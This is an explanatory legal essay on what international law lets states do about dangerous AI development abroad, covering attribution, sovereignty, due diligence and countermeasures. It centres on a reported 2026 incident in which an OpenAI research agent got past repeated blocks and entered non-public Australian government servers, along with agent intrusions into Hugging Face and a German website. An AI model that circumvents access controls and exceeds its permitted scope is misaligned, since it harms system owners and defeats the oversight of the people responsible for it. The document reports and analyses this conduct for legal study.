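# What international law allows states to do about dangerous AI development abroad

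## How international law sorts the responses open to a state

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It has no legislature and no police force, and one state can take another to court only if both have agreed to the court's jurisdiction. A state that suffers or fears harm therefore does much of its own enforcing, by protesting, cutting off trade, suspending a treaty or, rarely, using force. Much of the law on these responses grew out of disputes over things like mined straits and seized embassies. Governments now have to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), because a company in one country can train or run a system that does damage in another.

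Two situations, one real and one hypothetical, show how the responses differ. In the real one, the incident case, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and reached non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, nearly three months later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

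In the hypothetical training case, a private company is training a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. Its tests suggest that it will not be able to control the finished system, but it continues. The government of the country where the project runs (the host state) has read the test results and has the power to halt the training, but does nothing. Other governments find out. So far, the system has not left the company's computers, nobody abroad has suffered any loss, and the host state has not joined any AI treaty that it could be breaking. In a variant, the host state runs the project itself, for example through a defence laboratory, and the other facts stay the same. The host state then cannot argue that the dangerous conduct is a company's and that the state has no part in it.

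### Where the rules come from

The usual list of sources of international law is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. Treaties come first, and they bind only the states that join them. Custom binds states generally, even those that never signed anything. It forms when states act consistently in the belief that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this creates no legal duty because nobody thinks international law requires it. Similarly, if a dozen governments began testing AI models before release only because it seemed prudent, they would not create a customary duty to test.

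Judgments have a more modest role, since an ICJ judgment binds only the parties to the case and an advisory opinion binds nobody. But judges must work out what custom is before applying it, and other courts and governments treat their findings as strong evidence of it. A recent example is the ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly followed up with a resolution in May 2026. Global Issues' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) describes such opinions as non-binding but useful for clarifying what states must do.

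As of early December 2026, no treaty sets a general limit on frontier AI development. Baker (2024) found in *International law and advanced AI* that most international initiatives were non-binding. The Council of Europe had concluded a convention, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what a company may train. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi on 25 September 2026 produced nothing binding, only an agreement to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a mechanism for notifying incidents, Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. The headline of a 2026 article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, translates as "Five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress". In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup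 Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) urged their profession to start regulating AI as a matter of urgency, which suggests that binding limits did not yet exist.

The gap persists partly for political reasons. Baker pointed to the traditional reluctance of the United States and China to accept legal restrictions that touch their sovereignty or national security. Time is another obstacle, since the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than ten years to emerge from the first UN discussions. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada had proposed a more ambitious plan, to hand all of atomic power to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. Chesterman (2021) retells that history in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* to argue for an AI agency on the atomic model, with "red lines" against weaponised or uncontainable AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory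 Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both powers despite their rivalry. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is less optimistic and argues that fast progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis.

A treaty would make a breach much easier to establish. Baker's options include a duty to notify other states before training an advanced system, and a stricter duty to get their approval. If the host state in the training case had accepted either duty, it would be in breach as soon as it began training without the required notice or approval, however dangerous the model was. Without such a treaty, a complaining state must rely on general duties that are older than AI and much vaguer.

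### What makes an act wrongful, and what follows

The rules on what happens after a breach are in the 59 Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law, adopted them in August 2001. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Much of the useful detail is in the Commission's long commentary, published in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001).

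Under Article 2, an internationally wrongful act has two elements. The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that the law counts it as the state's own, and it must breach an obligation that binds the state at the time. The Commission deliberately left out what it called primary rules, which tell states what to do, and wrote only the secondary rules about what follows when a state breaks them. Nobody can therefore show from the Articles alone that reckless AI training is unlawful, and a complaining state has to find the obligation elsewhere.

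A state can also break international law by failing to act. The International Law Commission observed that cases based on omissions are at least as numerous as cases based on acts. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states. In the *Tehran* hostages case of 1980, the Court based Iran's responsibility on the "inaction" of authorities who should have stepped in. So the host state in the training case cannot avoid responsibility just by showing that it did nothing. Its inaction counts as its own conduct, and is wrongful if an obligation required it to act.

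The definition does not generally require damage, intent or negligence, though a layperson might expect it to. If a treaty obliges a state to pass a uniform law and the state fails to do so, it has breached the treaty even if no other state can point to a loss. Damage, intent or negligence matters only when the particular obligation requires it, so whether the absence of harm is relevant in the training case depends on the obligation at issue.

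Domestic law is not a defence under Article 3. The host state may be in breach even if a company holds every licence that the state issues. Conversely, a break-in can be a crime under Australian law without any state having committed an international wrong.

Once both elements are present, the responsible state has new duties on top of the old one, which stays in force. It must stop the act if the act is continuing, and offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances call for them. It must also make full reparation, which takes up to three forms:

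- **Restitution** puts things back as they were, unless that is impossible or wildly out of proportion to the benefit.
- **Compensation** covers whatever financial loss remains, including proven loss of profits.
- **Satisfaction** deals with injury that money cannot repair, for example through an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. It may not humiliate the responsible state.

As an illustration, if the United States were responsible for the intrusion in the incident case, restitution might mean deleting copied files, and compensation might cover the cost of investigating and securing the portal. Australia would probably care most about guarantees of non-repetition, since the access had ended before Australia learned of it. In the training case, there is no injury to repair, so the main demand would be that the host state end the breach, if there is one.

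### How much weight the Articles carry

The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in 2001 and commended them to governments without deciding their future, as the summary of the UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025) explains. In October and November 2025, the Assembly's legal committee again debated whether to turn them into a convention. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, several delegations wanted a convention for the sake of certainty and equality among states. Others feared that negotiations would unsettle rules that already work, and some of these said the Articles already largely reflect customary international law. The Assembly adopted its resolution on 15 December 2025, as listed in the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the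 General Assembly*. The resolution acknowledged that a growing number of courts and tribunals refer to the Articles, and postponed the decision on a convention until 2028.

The Articles largely, but not entirely, restate existing customary law. Britain's delegate, Reisman (2025), in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, ranked them among the Commission's most important achievements. The American delegate, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, accepted that many of them document well-accepted rules but maintained, without naming any, that "certain articles go beyond existing customary international law". The Commission itself described its work from the start as part codification and part "progressive development", meaning proposals for what the law ought to become. It acknowledged, for instance, that there is some progressive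 development in Article 48, which allows a state that has suffered no injury to demand reparation on behalf of those who have.

An article's standing can also change. In 1990 the arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* dispute between New Zealand and France called the Commission's draft on necessity "controversial". In 1997 the ICJ held in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam project on the Danube, that the conditions in the same draft reflected customary law. A government today can safely rely on the Articles for the two elements of a wrongful act and the duty of reparation. It needs to check the standing of each other provision separately, and to expect the other side to do the same.

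### Sorting the responses

A government that wants to react to an AI project abroad should first ask whether its planned act would break any obligation it owes to the host state. If it would not, the act is retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful and is available whether or not anyone has done wrong. The International Law Commission gave as examples limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid.

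If an act would breach international law, the government needs a legal ground for it, and each ground depends on a different fact. The Articles on State Responsibility contain six circumstances that excuse a breach, and three of them matter most for dangerous AI: self-defence, countermeasures and necessity. Decisions of the UN Security Council are a separate ground under the UN Charter, which Article 59 of the Articles leaves unaffected.

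| Response | What must exist first | Must the host state have broken the law? | What a state might try to justify with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Nothing, provided the act breaks no obligation | No | Ending voluntary research cooperation |
| Countermeasure | An internationally wrongful act by the target state | Yes | Suspending a duty under a trade treaty with the host state |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No | A remote operation, short of force, that halts the training |
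| Self-defence | An armed attack | A lesser breach is not enough | Military force |
| Security Council measures | A Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | No, a threat to the peace is enough | Mandatory sanctions |

The same act can belong in different rows of the table, depending on what the state has promised. If a state stops selling AI chips to the host state, that is retorsion if it never promised to supply them. If a trade agreement forbids stopping the sales and no exception applies, the state has to show a prior breach or a grave peril. Press labels are little help in classifying an act, because "sanction" can refer to almost anything in the table, and the Commission found the word too imprecise to use.

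The training case is much harder than it looks because, as the column on prior breach shows, a countermeasure is lawful only if the host state has committed a wrongful act. A state that acts on a sincere but mistaken belief about this has no defence on that ground. A plea of necessity does not depend on the other state's prior conduct, but the peril must be established objectively, and mere apprehension is not enough. An excuse is also temporary. Under Article 27, the original obligation revives as soon as the ground for ignoring it disappears, and the state may still owe compensation for losses. No excuse covers the breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which states may never depart, such as the bans on genocide and aggression.

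### Published positions on cyber operations

There is almost no state practice on dangerous AI development. Governments have said very little about how international law applies to AI agents that break into computers, but they have said a good deal about cyber operations. More than thirty have published their legal views on such operations, and in 2024 the African Union adopted a common position on behalf of its members. These positions address many of the questions that AI agents also raise, including when hacking breaches an obligation, how much a state must do about hackers on its territory, and what a victim may do in return.

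These positions have limited legal weight. A position does not bind other states or create a rule by itself, but it is evidence of legal conviction. Because official statements can also count as practice, many positions that agree can help form or confirm a custom. A state that has published a position will also find it hard to argue the opposite when its own agencies or companies are accused. These statements matter even more because the United States prefers rules that grow out of practice, as Thornton set out in the 2025 debate.

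But the positions conflict, sometimes on basic points. Britain has maintained since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids one state from intruding into another's computer systems. On that view, a covert intrusion that changes nothing may breach no obligation, even if a government agency carries it out. France said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems violates French sovereignty. Most positions are also general statements that governments drafted outside any live dispute, with human operators in mind.

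The positions describe what an agent does when it enters a government portal, though whether any state is responsible for that act is an open question. They fit a training run less well, because a run that has affected nothing outside the company's own data centre is hardly a cyber operation against anyone. A lawyer could still argue by analogy from what governments have written about the duty to control activities on their territory, but the host state would be free to reject the argument.

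## When a state answers for what a company's AI does

To hold the United States responsible for the Medicare intrusion, Australia would have to show that a private company's conduct legally counts as the conduct of the United States and that it broke an obligation owed to Australia. Australia would struggle to show the first, and governments disagree about the obligation.

### The incident case from June to November 2026

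The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the government's first public account of the incident. On 18 June, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicines. The model repeatedly ran into blocks, found ways around them, and got into non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia.

Much of the detail comes from emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Inside the portal, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had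 seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to report it, as Stone (2026) calculated in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. The company found the intrusion while reviewing old training and test runs, a review it began after its agents compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. In September, it emerged that a swarm of OpenAI agents had already taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, as Tsvetelina van Benthem recounts in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026).

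The notice to Australia was an email sent at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where Services Australia takes security tip-offs from the public. Staff found it the next afternoon. The agency alerted the national cyber security centre on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and he called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) described the incident as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

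Besides the Medicare portal, Smalley and Greig listed the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health as targets. OpenAI did not think the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare was serious enough to disclose, because it "seemed consistent with public access". That fits poorly with the failed attempt on non-public data that Information Age described. By October the company had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

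OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the review also set out options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. None of this binds AI companies yet. The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

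Australia framed its response in terms of domestic law. In his opening statement on 24 September, Albanese talked about possible criminal offences, a referral to the federal police and new AI standards. He did not mention international law or accuse the United States of anything. The review's *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released the same day, cover reporting duties, information-sharing, penalties and network security. They contain nothing on sovereignty or state responsibility. The closest they come is a mention of Australia's work towards common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

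Australia has not lost any legal rights by staying silent. Under Article 45 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state loses a claim only if it validly waives it or, by its conduct, acquiesces in its lapse, and a few months without a formal claim would hardly be enough. The silence also does not prove that Australia thinks no state broke the law, because a government may have diplomatic reasons for not raising a legal claim against its closest ally.

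### The company and the state

A state does not normally answer for what private persons do, even if they are its nationals and act from its territory. The United States therefore does not answer for OpenAI's conduct merely because the company has its headquarters there. The Articles on State Responsibility contain several exceptions, four of which could matter for an AI company. A state answers for its organs, for bodies with delegated public powers, for private persons acting on its instructions or under its control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

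**State organs.** Article 4 covers ministries, armed forces, courts, police and local authorities. Domestic law usually settles which bodies are organs, but a state cannot avoid responsibility simply by calling an organ private. The ICJ will treat a nominally private body as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is in effect its instrument. OpenAI falls far short of this test because it has its own managers, investors and paying customers. Heavy regulation would not make it an organ, just as a bank that needs a licence for almost everything it does is still private.

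A defence ministry's conduct, by contrast, is the state's conduct, and under Article 7 this is so even when an official exceeds his authority or disobeys orders. In the *Caire* claim of 1929, a French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible for officers who had shot a Frenchman after he refused their demand for money. Nobody had ordered the killing, but the officers had used their official position to carry it out. By the same logic, a ministry that trained the model itself could not disown an intrusion by proving that its agent had ignored instructions.

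Article 7 refers to organs, persons and entities, and an AI agent is arguably none of these. This probably makes little difference, because a lawyer can treat the agent as the ministry's equipment, like a missile that veers off course, and attribute the decision to build and run it to the officials who made that decision. The academic literature on military AI also applies the general rules. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, for example, treats the Commission's Articles as the authoritative codification.

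**Delegated public powers.** Under Article 5, a state answers for a private body that its law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, but only while the body is using that power. The International Law Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. The state may be responsible if such an airline wrongly detains a passenger at the border, but it is not responsible if the airline loses the passenger's suitcase.

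A government contract alone does not meet this test. In June 2025, the US Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. But selling software to a ministry is an ordinary commercial activity, and so is testing how well a model can find figures on medicine spending. A company might meet the test if a government authorised it to collect foreign intelligence or run offensive cyber operations on the government's behalf. Even then, the authority would cover only that work, and an unrelated experiment by the same company would remain private conduct.

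Some cases will be hard to classify. Contractors manage most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, which the government owns. If a contractor trained a dangerous model at one of these laboratories, a complaining state would need to read the contract and find out who gave the orders.

**Instructions and control.** Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is *Nicaragua*, which the ICJ decided in 1986. It concerned the contras, an armed group opposed to the left-wing Sandinista movement that had taken power in Nicaragua in 1979. The Court found that the United States had financed, trained, armed and organised the contras, and had helped select their targets and plan their operations. Nicaragua wanted the Court to attribute the contras' violations of humanitarian law to the United States.

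The Court refused to hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations, because even this degree of support did not show that it had directed or enforced those particular acts. To be responsible, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them.

The United States still lost most of the case, because the Court judged the country's own acts separately. It had paid people to lay mines in Nicaraguan harbours, and it had breached the rule against intervention by arming and funding the contras. Similarly, a government that supplies a reckless AI project with money and chips might not be responsible for what the project does, but providing that support is the government's own act and is unlawful if it breaches an obligation.

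The ICJ confirmed the test in 2007 in *Bosnian Genocide*. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible because it had financed and equipped those forces. Bosnia relied on a looser test from the 1999 *Tadić* judgment, in which the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had asked only whether a state had "overall control" of an organised armed group. The ICJ held that this test stretched the link between a state and private conduct almost to breaking point. It required instructions or effective control for each operation, and found neither. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide, so a state may have a duty to prevent conduct that is not its own.

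A good objection to the ICJ's test is that governments can escape responsibility for dangerous work by outsourcing it and avoiding precise orders. The counterargument is that a state should not answer for every act of a group it supports, including acts it opposed. Neither test helps Australia. Cory Alpert wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nothing suggests Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. Smalley and Greig reported that OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that the American government was steering them.

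If officials sat inside a private laboratory and chose which training runs went ahead, a complaining state could argue that they controlled the run in which an agent broke into a foreign server. The Commission's commentary could support either side. Under it, conduct that was only incidental to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control" is not attributed to the state. But a state that has effective control of the perpetrators cannot avoid responsibility merely because they ignored particular instructions.

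When a company's agent goes rogue, the state's responsibility therefore depends largely on what its officials controlled. If they decided to connect the model to the live internet and could monitor and stop it, the break-in looks like part of an operation under their control. If they only approved a research budget and a list of goals, it looks like conduct outside their control. The same software failure could have different legal results, because a state answers for a ministry's agent even when it disobeys, while a government working through a private laboratory may be able to argue that the agent's disobedience took it outside the state's control.

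Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's own if, and to the extent that, the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it. In the *Tehran* hostages case, the ICJ did not attribute the militants' initial seizure of the US embassy to Iran. Thirteen days later, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. That made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state.

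A state does not adopt a company's conduct merely by praising it or supporting it politically. If American diplomats defended OpenAI in talks with Australia, the United States would not be adopting the break-in. It would come closer to doing so if it took possession of the copied files and defended the operation as its own. In the training case, a host state that nationalised the laboratory and ordered the run to continue would be responsible for the training from then on under Article 4. Whether it was also responsible for the company's earlier conduct would depend on how clearly it adopted that conduct.

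Proving any of this takes evidence, and Stone points out that AI companies hold almost all of it. A victim can see that someone entered its server but not who approved the run or what warnings they had. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ let Britain rely more freely on inference because the evidence lay in territory under Albania's exclusive control. A court could treat a government whose officials run an AI project the same way. The argument is weaker where a private company keeps the logs, although the host state may have legal powers to demand them.

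### Whether a state-run break-in would violate sovereignty

If an American intelligence agency had run the agent and done exactly what OpenAI did, attribution would be easy, but Australia would still have to identify the obligation that the United States broke. The obvious candidate is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) covers this duty in the most detail. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is not binding, but government lawyers use it widely.

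One of the manual's two bases for a violation of sovereignty is infringement of the victim's territorial integrity. The experts agreed that a remote operation could infringe territorial integrity by causing physical damage, and generally agreed that it could also do so by making equipment stop working. They disagreed about operations with smaller effects. The Medicare agent's intrusion is the kind of operation they disagreed about, because the agent copied information and left a test file, and there are no reports that the portal stopped working. The rule protects territory, so it covers private servers as well as government ones. For example, a foreign agency that hijacked a German company's website could violate German sovereignty.

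The other basis is interference with, or usurpation of, inherently governmental functions, such as collecting taxes, holding elections or delivering social services. This doesn't require physical damage. Australia could argue that running Medicare is such a function and that the agent tampered with one of its servers. The counterargument is that the agent entered a statistics portal and people kept getting health care as before. Officials did have to investigate and secure the system, but if that were enough, almost every detected intrusion into a ministry would be a violation. Van Benthem suggests that it may matter whether a state has designated the affected systems as critical infrastructure or an essential service, as Britain did with data centres in 2024.

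Spying is also a problem, because states routinely copy each other's government files, and the Tallinn experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. An American agency could describe the Medicare operation as routine espionage. Australia's best answer is the test file, because the agent altered the server as well as reading from it.

The published state positions lead to different results on these facts:

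- The **African Union's** common position of 2024 sets no minimum level of harm. Unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state's territory is unlawful, so the break-in would be a violation.
- **France's** view of cyberattacks on its own systems would let Australia argue, by analogy, that the break-in was a violation.
- **Germany** accepted in 2021 that sovereignty is a binding rule, but excluded negligible physical effects and minor impairments of function. A small test file would probably fall below that threshold.
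- On **Britain's** view, Australia would need to find a different obligation.

Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, rejected a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations but accepted that the existing ban on intervention applies to them. That ban is narrower than a sovereignty rule would be, because in *Nicaragua* the ICJ made coercion the defining element of intervention. A state must be forcing another state's decision on a matter that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. An agent that looks up medicine spending does not force any such decision on Australia.

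Governments have practical reasons for these differences. A binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also limits its own operations abroad. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) contends that this trade-off influences both what states argue and where they argue it. A state with an active cyber command has more to lose from a strict rule than one that is mostly a target. AI agents may change this calculation, since a government that can break into foreign networks on purpose may also have agents that do so by accident.

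### Breaches that nobody intended

OpenAI explained that its models "took actions we did not intend". Van Benthem raises the question of whether a state could use the same explanation as a defence. In her hypothetical, a state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model, without its deployers' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. In her post, she assumes that the duty to respect sovereignty exists and looks for its elements in states' published positions.

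Whether intent matters depends on the particular obligation. The French and African Union positions focus on the attack or unauthorised access and its effects, and the Tallinn Manual's two bases also concern what happens to the victim. This supports liability without intent. However, the absence of an express intent requirement is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments had little reason to discuss intent, since a human hacker who enters a foreign ministry's network normally means to do so.

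In an older case, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, accidentally fell out of orbit in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, mainly under a treaty that makes states liable for damage from their space objects. It also argued that the satellite's entry into its airspace and the debris on its soil violated Canadian sovereignty, and that the trespass alone was enough to establish the violation. The Soviet Union paid three million dollars in 1981 without admitting liability. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what the law requires, but Canada did assert in a formal claim that an accident can violate sovereignty.

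A middle position would make a state responsible only for accidents it could have foreseen. internationallaw.blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that international law increasingly relies on effects, causation and foreseeability to keep states accountable. Under this approach, a state's responsibility would depend heavily on what the operators knew. Stone recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its tests satisfactorily. A state laboratory that had received similar warnings could hardly call a later intrusion unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which server the agent would enter.

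Lack of intent would help a state more under the British approach, because it is hard to coerce a government by accident and many lawyers think intervention requires an intention to coerce. An unplanned intrusion would then almost never be a breach, however careless the state had been.

A state that had breached the sovereignty rule might still plead *force majeure*, the excuse in Article 23 that applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. The International Law Commission's examples include military aircraft that bad weather forces into foreign airspace, and a government might compare its runaway agent to such an aircraft. But the excuse is not available if the state's own conduct, alone or with other causes, produced the situation, or if the state had assumed the risk. A laboratory that gives a model with reduced safeguards access to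 the live internet has contributed substantially to the situation. It would also struggle to show that the outcome was unavoidable, since OpenAI has now blocked live access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead.

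## The duty to stop one's territory being used to harm others

Australia also has a legal route against the United States that does not require OpenAI's conduct to count as American conduct. A state can break international law by allowing others to use its territory to harm another state. The breach is the state's own failure to act, so the victim does not have to prove who caused the damage, and nobody proved it in the leading case.

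### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north from Corfu through a strait close to the Albanian coast. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and considered it safe. Near the Bay of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain put the toll at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield in the same place, inside Albanian waters.

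Britain suspected that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness said he had seen the ships take on mines at a Yugoslav port shortly before the explosions. The International Court of Justice found in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) that this was not enough to support such a serious charge, and concluded that the minelayers "remain unknown". Britain won on a fallback argument that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

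Albania's control of its waters did not prove that knowledge. The Court held that control alone does not show that a state knew, or should have known, about every unlawful act within its borders, and does not shift the burden of proof. But Britain could rely on inferences if they left no room for reasonable doubt.

The Court concluded that Albania had known about the minelaying. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait since May 1946 and had fired at two British cruisers. After the explosions, it protested against the British minesweeping but not against the minefield, and it did not open an investigation. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area and passed about 500 metres from the shore. When the experts tested visibility with a small, blacked-out ship on a moonless night, people at one of Albania's look-out posts could see and hear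 it.

Because Albania knew about the minefield, it had to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. The mines may have been laid as late as the night before, which would have left little time for a general notice, but an Albanian look-out post reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody warned them. The International Court of Justice called these failures "grave omissions". According to the Court's own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), it held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five and later set compensation at £843,947.

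The Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the mines without permission. Albania's breach did not entitle Britain to enter and remove the danger itself.

### A duty of effort

The Court based Albania's duties on considerations of humanity, the freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow the use of its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". A claim based on this last obligation has five parts. Someone must use the host state's territory, and the use must be contrary to another state's rights. The host state must know about the use or, on a wider view, ought to know about it. It must be able to act, and it must fail to take feasible measures.

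The standard is due diligence. A state complies if it makes reasonable efforts, even if the harm still happens, and what is reasonable depends on its means. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ considered how much influence Serbia had over the killers. Serbia could not have excused itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because it breached its duty by not making them.

An older dispute also involved a private company. During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The American minister in London warned the British government, but it acted too late to stop the ship from sailing. The *Alabama* then destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. In 1872, arbitrators held that Britain had failed to use due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage by the *Alabama* and other raiders. But the two governments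 had written the duty into a treaty before the arbitration, and Kenny (2023) notes that states never generally accepted the arbitrators' interpretation of it.

Kenny goes further and argues that there is no free-standing duty of due diligence, and that a state owes diligence only where a specific rule requires it. He reads *Corfu Channel* as a case about the right of ships to pass through the strait, and sees Albania's duty to warn as following from that right. He also relies on *Bosnian Genocide*, in which the ICJ held that duties to prevent vary with the instrument and the acts concerned, and said it did not intend to set a general rule.

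The wording of *Corfu Channel* is hard to confine in this way, because the Court listed the obligation about territory separately from the freedom of navigation and said that every state has it. Penelope Ridings, a member of the International Law Commission, argued in *La diligence due en droit international* (2024) that the ICJ's language does not limit diligence to environmental damage, and pointed to cases about embassies and armed groups.

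Even on the broad reading, Australia has to name a right that the intrusion affected. On Kenny's reading, it must also show that the rule protecting that right requires other states to restrain private persons, so a rule that only forbids governments from hacking each other would not be enough.

### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

Governments at the United Nations have discussed how this duty applies to cyber operations for more than a decade. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces how the language developed. In 2015, a group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A second group said in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge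 if it is aware of such an act or another state has notified it in good faith. The group said the state should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity.

The experts presented all of this as a voluntary norm of responsible behaviour. States kept that label in the final report of the UN OEWG (2025), a working group open to every UN member. The report reaffirmed eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms". A government that ignores such a norm may face criticism, but ignoring it is not in itself an internationally wrongful act.

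Kenny argues that the label shows states do not believe they have a legal duty here, and that no custom can form without that belief. This is a strong argument against a new customary rule specific to cyberspace, but a weaker one against the older rule in *Corfu Channel*, which the Court did not limit to any technology. The 2021 group also stated that norms and existing international law sit alongside each other. If the older rule already covers computers, governments did not repeal it by restating part of it as a norm.

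States disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation. In 2019, France described it as a customary obligation that applies to cyber operations, and the Netherlands said it regards the principle as an obligation in its own right. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) names Israel, Canada and Britain as states that treat it as voluntary.

Statements by Israel and Britain support her. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that he had not seen the practice or legal conviction needed for a customary rule. Britain argued in 2021 that because states call the expectation non-binding, there is not yet enough practice for a specific rule on cyberspace. Canada's position is less clear. According to Digital Watch, it was among the delegations at a 2025 UN session that were disappointed at how little a draft contained on due diligence and other legal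 topics. Canada evidently wants the duty discussed, but that does not mean it accepts being bound by one.

The positions of Australia and the United States, the two governments in the incident case, matter more than any of these. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction that would make due diligence a general obligation under international law. This objection is broader than the British one, which is limited to cyberspace. The United States could therefore answer an Australian claim by denying that the rule exists, and could show that it took this view well before the dispute.

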